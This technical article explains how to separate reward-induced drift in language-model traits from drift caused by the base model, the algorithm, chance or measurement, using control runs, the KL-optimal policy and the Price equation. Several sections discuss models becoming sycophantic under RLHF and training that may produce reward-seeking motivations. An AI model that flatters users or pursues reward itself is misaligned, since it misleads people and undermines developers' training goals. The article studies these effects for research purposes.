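# Control objectives for telling reward-induced drift from drift that comes from the base model

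## What drift is and where it can come from

Drift is a change in the average of some trait of a language model's outputs that appears after developers have optimized the model against a reward, a numerical score for how good each output is. A trait is any measurable property, such as the length of answers or how often they flatter the user or contain computer code. Developers want some of this drift, since training is meant to change the outputs. But much of it is unintended, and then the cause matters, because a better reward will not remove a change that the reward did not produce.

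A behavior can become more common during training even when the reward doesn't favor it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) further trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model that specializes in mathematics. Before this training, 65.0% of its answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, contained Python code. The model couldn't run the code, so it wrote its own prediction of the output. In one run, the team replaced the usual reward for correct answers with a random reward of 1 or 0, each equally likely regardless of the answer's content. The share of answers containing Python rose to as much as 95.6%.

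The coin flips carried no information about Python or correctness, so the content of the reward cannot have taught the model to write more code. Someone who saw only those two percentages, and did not know about the coin, could plausibly have attributed the increase to a reward for right answers, because answers with Python were right far more often than answers without it.

### Models, rewards and optimization

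A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Sampling one token after another produces a response, so for each prompt the model defines a probability distribution over whole responses. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, a distribution over possible actions is called a policy. The base model, or generator, is the model before the optimization under study, and its output distribution is its prior. Which model counts as the base therefore depends on which training stage someone studies. If developers train a model in three stages and the study covers the third, the base model is the one the second stage produced.

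The reward usually comes from a model trained on human preferences or from a program that checks the response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF; see Lambert's 2025 textbook of the same name), people choose the response they prefer from pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences, and its score for a new response serves as the reward. A reward model can learn any regularity in the comparisons, including ones that nobody intended. If the annotators tended to prefer long answers, length may raise the score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward. It checks a final answer against a known solution or runs tests on code, and typically returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

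Training then repeats a short loop, the policy-gradient method:

- Sample several responses to a prompt from the current policy.
- Score each response.
- Compare each score with a baseline. In GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, the baseline is the average score of the responses to that same prompt.
- Adjust the model's weights so that responses above the baseline become more probable and responses below it less probable.

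If every response gets the same score, none is above or below the average, so the weights don't change. Shao and colleagues checked this by setting the probability of a reward to zero, and the model did not change. Rewards assigned by coin flip do change the weights, because they randomly put some responses above the average and others below it.

Many training recipes also charge a price for moving away from a reference model, usually the base model. The standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

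$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

the average, over samples from $P$, of how much more probable $P$ makes them than $Q$ does, on a logarithmic scale. With natural logarithms, as here, the unit is the nat. A policy that dropped half of its equally likely responses and doubled the probability of the rest would have moved 0.69 nats. A policy that raised a yes-or-no trait from 65% to 95.6% of its sampled responses would have moved at least 0.28 nats, whatever else had changed in the text.

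With this price included, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how much distance costs. The second term is the KL penalty. It holds back drift of every kind, wanted or not. It is also less common than it was: Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 course on training after pretraining, notes that the recipes for the large open models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 leave it out. Without it, no term in the objective pulls the policy back when it wanders for reasons unrelated to the reward.

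Developers can optimize outputs without changing the model's weights by using inference-time search. The simplest form is best-of-n, which samples n responses from the base model, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. If longer responses tend to score higher, the selected responses will be longer than average, so the system's outputs drift even though the model hasn't changed. More elaborate methods score partial answers and extend the promising ones, or rewrite the best candidates over several generations.

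### Five sources of drift

Drift sometimes comes from the reward, which is what most people suspect first. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) examines why the company's chat models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere. This alone proves little about training, because the instructions for the personality asked for playful language anyway. OpenAI found better evidence by comparing the reward scores of training outputs that contained the creature words with those of outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the creature outputs higher.

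Mentions then rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions, although developers had applied the reward only with them. Drift can therefore come from a reward even when it appears in conditions where that reward was never applied. However, OpenAI's account does not include a training run that lacked only this reward, so it is unclear how much of the rise the reward caused.

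Drift can also come from the base model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python in most of its answers before it was trained with random rewards. Models that never wrote code before training, such as OLMo2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, did not start writing it under the same rewards. Generator-prior drift is drift towards what the base model already favours, and it persists when the reward carries no information.

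A base model affects the results of training through more than the responses it generates. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with two checkpoints (saved states) of one OLMo-2 model, the later of which had seen an additional 5 billion tokens of curated text. In 16 paired runs, both checkpoints trained on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. With responses from the earlier checkpoint, average accuracy on arithmetic problems rose by 0.6 percentage points for the earlier checkpoint and 4.5 for the later one. With responses from the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. The responses and rewards were identical for both checkpoints, so they cannot explain the difference between their gains.

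A reward can also shape a base model indirectly, through its training data. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. This later model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did. A study of only the last stage of its training would have to treat the goblins as part of the model's prior, even though an earlier reward probably put them there.

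Drift can also come from the training algorithm. GRPO normally includes clipping, which stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion. With a 20% cap, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Shao and colleagues suspect that this unevenness made training on random rewards consistently favour what the model already tended to do. When they removed clipping, the rise in Python no longer appeared reliably, and accuracy went up in some runs and down in others. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a different effect of clipped training on random rewards, in which the updates mainly change the policy's entropy, meaning how widely it spreads its probability over different outputs. Both effects would be algorithm-induced drift. A bias towards longer or shorter answers caused by how a particular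 program averages over tokens would be too. Lambert, a co-author of the coin-flip study, raised that possibility in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

The clipping explanation is not settled. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, discusses two competing explanations for the accuracy gains that came with the extra Python. One is that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. The other is that strong models improve under random rewards for reasons other than clipping.

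Researchers can easily underestimate the role of chance because training runs are expensive and they often do only one. Sampling is random, so two runs with identical settings produce different responses and updates. Their policies then diverge, which makes later responses differ even more. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average from the earlier one's responses, but a researcher who did only the best run would have reported a gain of 66.5 points, from 13.5% to 80.0%.

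Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, produced a more striking range of personas from a small chat model, Qwen3.5-2B, by using the model's own grades for its answers as the reward. All 60 runs began from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but half used one wording of the request for a grade and half used another. One model ended up professing love for the universe, another sounded like a party loyalist, and another produced incoherent hyphenated text. Zhong describes the work as a toy project, and the design probably exaggerates the role of chance, because the grader changes along with the model and can amplify an early random difference.

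Finally, a change in how the model is measured can look like drift. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is so sensitive to prompt wording that Shao and colleagues could raise its score before any training by adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt. When they forced every answer to open with a sentence announcing a solution in Python, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any change to the weights. That is about 70% of the 21.4 points that training on coin flips added. An evaluator who used slightly different prompts before and after training could therefore record a large drift that training didn't cause. In live products, a new release can attract different users with different requests, so a word count over all traffic mixes changes in the model with changes in what people ask.

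These sources of drift interact, so their contributions do not simply add up. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical analysis of one trait, agreement with a belief that the user has expressed. To a first approximation, the direction of drift depends on whether the base model's responses that endorse the belief receive a higher average reward than those that do not. The reward model supplies the scores, but the base model determines which responses there are to score. If the base model never produced an agreeable answer, there would be nothing for the reward to amplify. Clipping, according to Shao and colleagues, likewise acts on a habit the base model already has. It therefore makes little sense to ask what fraction of such drift comes from the reward and what fraction from the model, but an experiment can show what would have happened with a different reward and the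 same model.

### Why a before-and-after comparison cannot assign a cause

Comparing the base model with the finished system is the right way to find out whether a trait has drifted. It cannot identify the cause, because all five sources of drift can act between the two measurements.

A control run repeats the optimization with one ingredient changed and everything else kept the same, including the base model, the prompts, the algorithm's settings, the number of updates and the final test. Each condition in such an experiment is called an arm. Suppose flattery appears in 20% of a model's answers before training and 35% afterwards, and that it reaches 30% in an arm trained with coin-flip rewards. If repeated runs of each arm agree closely, the information in the reward added only 5 of the 15 points of drift, and the other 10 would have appeared without it. If the coin-flip arm had stayed at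 20%, the information in the reward would have accounted for all 15 points, even though the before-and-after figures would be the same.

A control tests only the ingredient it changes. Replacing the reward with coin flips leaves both the base model and the algorithm in place, so separating their effects requires changing the model or switching off a feature of the algorithm, such as clipping. A control can also mislead when two causes are each enough to produce the drift. With rewards for correct answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used Python in about 90% of its responses within the first 15 training steps, a level it reached much later with coin-flip rewards. The coin-flip run shows that informative rewards are not necessary for the rise, but they may still have contributed in the run that had them, and the faster rise there suggests that they did. With further training on rewards for correct answers,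 Python use fell again as the model became more accurate in plain language, so which run uses more Python depends on when the experimenter measures it.

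## Stating the question: which difference counts as the reward's effect

To ask what caused a drift, an experimenter needs two optimized systems that differ only in their reward. Write $T(M)$ for the average level of a trait in the outputs of a base model $M$, and $T(M,A,r)$ for its level after algorithm $A$ has trained that model on reward $r$. Let $r_0$ be a reward that carries no information about the outputs, such as a coin flip. The drift then splits into two parts:

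$$T(M,A,r)-T(M)=\underbrace{T(M,A,r)-T(M,A,r_0)}_{\text{reward-induced drift}}+\underbrace{T(M,A,r_0)-T(M)}_{\text{drift without information}}$$

Training is random, so each $T(M,A,\cdot)$ stands for an average over repeated runs.

This equation holds for any $r_0$ because the added and subtracted terms cancel. The choice of $r_0$ determines what the difference measures, so a question about the reward's effect is incomplete until it specifies the replacement reward. If the experimenter replaces a reward model's scores with coin flips, the difference measures the effect of all the information in those scores. If the experimenter instead uses the same reward model with its preference for long answers removed, the difference measures the effect of that preference alone.

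For an idealized kind of training, the difference can be worked out on paper, which makes it easier to see what it depends on.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

With the base model $\pi_0$ as the reference model, the KL-penalized objective for a single prompt $x$ is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}.$$

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

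$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

In terms of this distribution, the objective is $J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

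The ideal optimizer therefore multiplies each response's probability under the base model by a factor that grows with the reward. With $\beta=1$, if one response's reward is one point higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by $e$, about 2.72. A response with zero probability under the base model stays at zero, however high its reward.

Now let $s(x,y)$ be the amount of some trait in a response. Its average under the best policy is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[s\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z$, and since $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the base model, subtracting the trait's original average leaves a covariance:

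$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(s,\,e^{r/\beta})}{Z}\approx\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(s,r).$$

The approximation replaces $e^{r/\beta}$ with $1+r/\beta$, which works when the penalty is strong enough to keep the policy near the base model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves both versions (its $\beta$ is $1/\beta$ here). We can estimate every quantity on the right before any training by sampling from the base model and scoring the samples.

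For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the covariance is easy to read. If a share $p$ of the base model's responses have the trait, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(s,r)=p(1-p)\,(\bar r_1-\bar r_0),$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards of responses with and without it. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at 50% and vanishes at 0% and 100%. A model that almost always does one thing gives the reward little to work with.

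### A worked example with Python

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers to Shao and colleagues' test problems. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, against 35.0% for the rest. Suppose an ideal optimizer trains this model at $\beta=1$, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For now, we treat all the problems as a single prompt.

An answer's weight is $e$ if it is correct and 1 if it is wrong. The average weight of an answer with code is $1+0.609\,(e-1)=2.046$, and without code it is $1+0.350\,(e-1)=1.601$. The new share of answers with code is

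$$\frac{0.65\times 2.046}{0.65\times 2.046+0.35\times 1.601}=70.4\%.$$

The first-order law gives nearly the same result with less work. The change is $0.65\times 0.35\times(0.609-0.350)=0.059$, which takes the share to 70.9%. With coin-flip rewards, every answer has the same expected reward of 0.5, so the weights cancel and the share stays at 65%. The reward-induced drift in this example is 5.4 percentage points.

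Weakening the penalty increases the drift, but only up to a limit. As $\beta$ approaches zero, wrong answers disappear and the share of code approaches its share among the base model's correct answers, which is 76.4%. The first-order law fails long before $\beta$ reaches zero, giving an impossible share of 123.9% at $\beta=0.1$.

Real training doesn't stay within these bounds. When Shao and colleagues rewarded correct answers, their model passed 76.4% almost at once. In their coin-flip run, the share of code rose by as much as 30.6 points, where the ideal optimizer would produce no change. The optimum of the coin-flip objective is the base model itself, so the rise must come from how the algorithm updates the policy with a limited number of samples, where details such as clipping matter.

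Averages over many problems can hide what happens on each one, which may also explain the run with correct answers. An optimizer can make one answer to a problem more likely than another, but it can't make the problem itself more common, so the covariance has to be calculated for each prompt and then averaged. On problems that the model solves only with code, the ideal share of code would rise towards 100%, so the true ceiling could be higher than 76.4%.

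It could also be lower. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. The model writes code for 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, and it solves 75.4% of the easy ones and 28.3% of the hard ones whether it writes code or not. Over the whole test, 65% of answers contain code, and accuracy is 60.9% with code and 35.0% without, as before. But code makes no difference to the reward on any given problem, so the ideal optimizer would leave the share of answers with code at 65%. Forecasting drift from a base model therefore requires several sampled answers per prompt, however many prompts there are.

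### Why there is no percentage due to each

The best policy multiplies the base model's probabilities by a function of the reward, so the reward's effect depends on the base model. The table applies the same correctness reward at $\beta=1$ to three imaginary base models that use code at different rates. Where a model gives both kinds of answer, its accuracies with and without code are the same as in the example.

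| Code before training | After training on coin flips | After training on correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 70.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 12.4% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward adds 5.4 points, 2.4 points or nothing, depending on the model. A system that started at 65% and trained on correctness uses code 60.4 points more than one that started at 10% and trained on coin flips. If we start from the second system and change the reward first, we attribute 2.4 points of this difference to the reward and 58 to the model. If we change the model first, we attribute 5.4 points to the reward and 55 to the model. Both calculations are correct, and nothing about the models or the reward favours one order.

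A standard solution is the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory that averages a factor's contribution over all possible orders. Here it would credit the reward with 3.9 points. In *CO-GRAFT*, Selvendran (2026) used it to divide up the gains from reinforcement learning in search agents, which are language models that look things up before answering. The trained agent and its untrained version answered questions together, and either could do each of four jobs: reasoning, deciding whether to search, writing the query and extracting the answer. Selvendran tested all 16 ways of assigning the jobs to calculate each job's share of the gain. Writing queries never accounted for more than 15%. With smaller base models, part of the gain came from combining trained reasoning with trained decisions about whether to search, which Selvendran recorded in separate interaction terms.

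Shapley values are a reasonable convention when somebody needs shares that add up, but 3.9 points is not the result of any experiment in the table. The effect of replacing this reward with coin flips, for this base model and algorithm, doesn't depend on a convention. For the model that starts at 65%, that effect is 5.4 points.

The same product of prior and reward appears in the behavioral selection model, a more speculative model that predicts what motivations an AI system will acquire in training. In this model, patterns of computation inside the system gain influence when they lead to behavior that training reinforces. Several motivations can earn equally high reward, such as wanting to do the task well and wanting the reward itself, and which one prevails then depends on how likely each was beforehand. *Physics of RL* turns part of this argument into a toy model of when training produces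 reasoning about reward. In the toy model, more diverse training tasks can offset a lower prior probability of such reasoning, and the boundary between training that produces it and training that doesn't is roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. Although this result comes from a toy model, it illustrates why evidence that a reward favors some behavior is not enough to predict that the behavior will take over.

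### Sycophancy and the limits of the average

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* applies the covariance law to the rate at which a model endorses the user's position when that position is wrong. Earlier evidence that this rate rises after training on human preferences is mostly observational, and often doesn't show whether the learned reward, the algorithm or both are responsible.

Under weak optimization the direction of the drift depends on average rewards, but under stronger optimization the highest rewards matter more. Suppose a base model agrees with the user half the time. Corrections always score 0.5, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, score 3. Agreeing answers average only 0.3, so under weak optimization ($\beta=10$) agreement falls slightly, to 49.6%. Under stronger optimization ($\beta=1$) it rises to 63.8%, because the exponential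 gives much more weight to the few answers that score 3. A weakly optimized pilot run could therefore show a small drift in the opposite direction from the full run, even with the same reward and base model.

Best-of-n selection follows a similar law, with ranks in place of exponentials. If $U(y)$ is the share of the base model's responses that score no higher than $y$, and ties are rare, then keeping the best of $n$ samples multiplies the probability of $y$ by $nU(y)^{n-1}$. With two samples, a response at the top becomes twice as likely, and one in the middle keeps the same probability. The change in a trait is $n$ times its covariance with $U^{n-1}$, so here too the top of the reward distribution matters more as optimization gets stronger.

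The paper then traces the reward gap to the preference for agreement shown by the people who compared the answers. In its experiments with several models, datasets and ways of adding bias to the preference data, such gaps were common and their sign predicted the direction of the drift. This is good evidence that the reward was a cause of sycophancy in those settings.

The argument also relies on the premise that optimization can amplify a bias but cannot create one, so the bias must come from the learned reward. This premise holds for the ideal optimizer, for which an uninformative reward changes nothing, but not for every training run, since Python use in Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose under a reward with no bias. An experimenter would still want to see what happens without the reward gap before concluding that it caused the sycophancy in a particular system.

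The paper's proposed remedy could serve as such a test. It subtracts a penalty for agreement from the reward. The penalty is just large enough to make the ideal policy no more sycophantic than the base model, while keeping that policy as close as possible to the one ordinary training would have produced. If sycophancy still rose in a run with this corrected reward, the cause would be something the ideal analysis leaves out.

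### The Price equation

Everything so far has compared a base model with an ideal endpoint. Biologists have a different tool that applies to any single step of change, ideal or not. George Price published it in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait, such as height, changes from one generation to the next. In the form given by Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, it is

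$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z=\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)+\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z],$$

where $z$ is an individual's trait, $w$ is its fitness (roughly, how many offspring it leaves) and $\bar w$ is the average fitness. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The other term covers differences between parents and their offspring, such as those that mutation causes.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the same equation for language models. The population is now the set of all pairs of a prompt and a response, and a training update changes how probable each pair is. Let $\omega$ be a pair's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Let $s$ be its trait score before the update and $s+\Delta s$ its score afterwards. Averages over the new policy are the same as averages over the old one weighted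 by $\omega$, so

$$\begin{aligned}\Delta T&=\mathbb{E}[\omega(s+\Delta s)]-\mathbb{E}[s]\\&=\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[s]+\mathbb{E}[\omega\Delta s]\\&=\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)}_{\text{selection}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\omega\Delta s]}_{\text{transmission}},\end{aligned}$$

with every average on the right taken over the policy before the update. The last line uses the fact that $\omega$ averages to 1, because probabilities sum to 1 both before and after. The derivation also assumes that the update doesn't create responses that had zero probability before it.

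For most traits that matter to users, transmission is zero. An answer that contains Python still contains it after the weights change, so $\Delta s=0$ and all of the drift comes from selection. Transmission can be nonzero when the score depends on the model's internal state, since an update can change how the model represents the same text. It can also be nonzero in search methods that rewrite candidates, because a rewritten answer may score differently from its parent.

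The covariance law for the ideal optimizer is a special case. Putting $\omega=e^{r/\beta}/Z$ into the selection term gives the earlier formula. In the Python example, a correct answer has $\omega=1.44$ and a wrong one has $\omega=0.53$, and the covariance of these weights with the presence of code is 0.054, the same 5.4 points as before. The reward alone determines $\omega$ in this case, whereas in real training $\omega$ is whatever the update produces.

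### Testing the equation on language models

The Price equation follows from definitions, so no experiment could refute it, but an experiment can test whether a manageable number of samples is enough to estimate its terms. It may not be, because a response's $\omega$ is the product of the factors by which its tokens' probabilities changed. If each of 500 tokens became 1% more probable, the response would become about 145 times more probable, and a few such responses could dominate an estimate.

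Soubki and colleagues started with a simulation small enough that the final calculation needed no sampling. It had 512 prompts with 16 possible responses each. Every response had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward, and a trait that did not affect the reward but could be correlated with quality. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, without clipping or a KL penalty, the trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative, an effect they call hitchhiking. Dmitry Belyaev's breeding of silver foxes is a biological parallel. He selected only for tameness, but floppy ears and spotted coats also appeared within a few generations.

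They then trained a small chat model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Except in a control condition, each training prompt included a hint that another person had suggested one of the options. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each condition had three runs with different random seeds, and all conditions used the same three sets of underlying problems. Each run lasted 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question.

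To measure sycophancy, the team gave the models 512 questions, each in two versions with different wrong hints. They counted how often a model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it, and subtracted how often it chose that answer when the hint suggested a different wrong one. A model that is merely bad at arithmetic scores near zero, since its mistakes don't follow the hints.

When trained without hints, the model learned the arithmetic, answering 99% of questions correctly when they came without a hint, and its sycophancy barely changed. Sycophancy also barely changed when the training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time (25% is chance with four options). But one of the three runs at 50%, and two of the three at each of 75% and 90%, ended up following almost every wrong hint. At the end of training, the estimates from the Price equation differed from the measured change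 in sycophancy by less than 0.016 in every condition, averaged over the three runs.

The comparison between conditions shows that learning arithmetic under this reward was not enough to make the model sycophantic. The effect appeared only where following the hint was a better strategy than guessing. However, all six conditions used the same reward for correct answers and differed only in their prompts, which changed how closely agreement correlated with reward. None of the runs used an uninformative reward, so the experiment can't show how much sycophancy would have developed with accurate hints and rewards assigned by coin flip.

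Chance also had a large effect. At 90% accuracy, two runs became almost completely sycophantic and the third did not, although all three had the same reward and the same kind of hints. The Price estimates could track both outcomes because they use the probabilities after each update, which already reflect its result.

In a further experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on grade-school word problems and tracked 15 internal features. A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, had identified these features from activity at the model's twelfth layer. Before training, five features were strongly associated with correct answers, five with wrong answers and five with neither. Training could change only the layers after the twelfth, so the same text always produced the same feature scores and transmission stayed at zero.

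Over 20 updates, the estimated changes had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured ones and a regression slope of 1.02, where 1 would mean that the estimates were right in size as well as direction. Features associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. These changes levelled off after three to five updates, while accuracy continued to improve. The direction of the changes is more useful evidence about the reward than the close fit, because the team measured the associations before training began, and they roughly predicted the direction of each feature's change, though not its size.

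### What the selection term contains

In the Price equation, "selection" means only that some responses became more probable than others, whether or not the reward was the cause. Whether an answer uses Python is fixed by its text, so transmission was zero in the coin-flip run. The selection terms from all the updates up to the peak of Python use must therefore have added up to the full 30.6-point rise, even though the reward contributed no information to any of them.

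Python would count as a hitchhiker in that run under the formal definition in *Trait Hitchhiking*. The definition requires that the reward doesn't explicitly target the trait and that the average selection term isn't zero, but it doesn't require any correlation between the trait and the reward. Soubki and colleagues say that the equation accounts for change that has already happened and cannot forecast training. It also cannot distinguish a change produced by the reward from one produced by clipping or an unlucky batch, because all of these act through $\omega$.

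Part of the selection term can be tied to the reward by regression. If the best straight-line fit of $\omega$ to the reward $r$ has slope $b$, and $\varepsilon$ is what the line leaves unexplained, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)=b\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,s)+\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon,s).$$

In the ideal example with rewards of 0 and 1, the line fits perfectly and the first term on the right is the full 5.4 points. In a coin-flip run, that term is about zero and the whole change is in the remainder. Between these extremes, the split is harder to interpret. A network uses the same weights for many responses, so rewarding one answer can also raise the probability of similar answers that would have earned nothing. The reward causes that increase, but the regression would put it in the remainder. Frank makes a related point about biology, where the usefulness of dividing a total change depends on the problem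 and partly on the preferences of whoever divides it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to separate the pressures more finely. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several models and training pipelines. The framework is meant to help developers find the pressure that makes a misaligned trait more common, so they can change that pressure instead of treating the symptom. It is also meant to provide numbers for discussions of how traits change, which now rely mostly on qualitative arguments.

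Measuring the selection term is still useful alongside a control run because it shows when the drift happened. An experimenter can estimate the term at each update in two arms, one with the real reward and one with coin-flip rewards, and compare them. The comparison is cleanest at the first update because both arms start from the same model. After that, each arm samples from a policy that its own earlier updates have changed, so a gap between the arms at step 50 may reflect the reward's effect at that step or a difference from the first few steps that has grown since.

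## Runs with no reward: the frozen model, constant reward and KL-only training

The control for drift that takes the least compute involves no training. The experimenter samples the base model again, with the prompts and settings of the final test, and checks whether the trait has changed. Because the weights are the same, any difference comes from chance or from the measurement.

Two measurements of the same model can differ visibly by chance alone. Suppose a model writes Python in 65% of its answers, and the experimenter samples one answer to each of 500 problems. The difference between two such measurements has a standard deviation of up to 3 percentage points (less if the model usually picks the same language for a given problem). A drift of 4 points after training would therefore be weak evidence that training changed the model.

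Sampling the frozen model also shows the effect of changing the prompt or the decoding, which is the procedure for picking tokens from the model's probabilities. At temperature 1 the sampler follows those probabilities exactly, and at lower temperatures it favours the likelier tokens. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) reported two baselines for untrained Qwen2.5-7B, one with a chat template around the question and one without. They also tested every trained model at the temperature used in its training. If it is unclear which prompt produced an old baseline, sampling the frozen model with each candidate prompt shows how much apparent drift the prompt could explain.

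### Constant reward

A frozen model can't reveal faults in the training software, but a run in which every response gets the same score can. GRPO converts the scores for one prompt into advantages,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Equal scores make every advantage zero, so the model should stand still. The same thing happens in ordinary training whenever a model gets all its answers to a problem right, or all of them wrong.

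If the model changes anyway, either the software has a bug or another term is affecting the updates, such as a forgotten bonus for formatting. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update, is usually harmless. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a decay coefficient of 0.1, it shrinks them by only 0.003% over 300 updates. Rounding errors can matter more. The computed average of eight copies of 0.1 may not be exactly 0.1, and Adam, a standard rule for updating weights, can turn such tiny errors into steps of ordinary size because it scales each step by the recent size of the gradients. A constant reward of exactly 0 avoids this problem.

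The control also depends on the algorithm's baseline. Without one, a constant reward of 1 makes every sampled response more probable at the expense of those that the model happened not to produce. These pushes cancel only on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla\ln\pi(y)]=\sum_y\pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y)}{\pi(y)}=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0.$$

In any one batch they don't cancel, and the model wanders.

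### KL-only training

A KL-only run removes the reward and keeps the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The gradient of the divergence is

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\,\nabla\ln\pi(y)\right].$$

If the run starts from its reference model, the logarithm is zero for every response, so a correct implementation produces no update apart from rounding error.

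KL-only training that starts from a drifted checkpoint measures the pull back towards the reference model. An experimenter could take a model whose Python share rose from 65% to 95% during training, switch off the reward, keep the KL penalty, and track how fast the share falls. The speed indicates how strongly the penalty was restraining the original run, but it doesn't show what caused the drift, because the penalty acts on drift from any cause.

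KL-only training can return a model to the reference slowly even when the code has no bug. If a single parameter $\theta$ sets the log-odds of a yes-or-no trait with probability $p$, the gradient of the KL divergence is $p(1-p)(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the trait appears half the time and about 0.01 when it appears 99% of the time, so the pull is weak on a model that has almost stopped varying.

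Some recipes also move the reference during training. For example, *ARMOR* (2026) resets it to the best model so far, to suit long training runs. After each reset the penalty is zero, and nothing pulls the policy back to the original base model. In a KL-only run, a correct penalty would still hold the model in place, but if noise moved the model, the penalty would no longer reverse that movement after the next reset. If chance shifted a trait by about 1 point between resets, with no preferred direction, the typical displacement after 25 resets would be about 5 points. The distance to the current reference could stay small, so the experimenter should also measure the distance to the base model.

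### When the KL gradient is wrong

Calculating the divergence exactly would mean summing over every possible response, so training software estimates it from samples. With $\rho=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, two common estimates are

$$k_1=-\ln\rho,\qquad k_3=\rho-1-\ln\rho.$$

Both have the right average, and $k_3$ usually varies less. But training uses the gradient, and an accurate estimate of a quantity doesn't guarantee an accurate gradient. Changing the weights changes the value of the estimate for each response and also how often the model produces that response:

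$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[k]=\mathbb{E}[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\ln\pi(y)].$$

The update contains only the first term if the programmer puts the estimate in the loss, the function that the software differentiates, and only the second if the programmer subtracts the estimate from the reward as a plain number.

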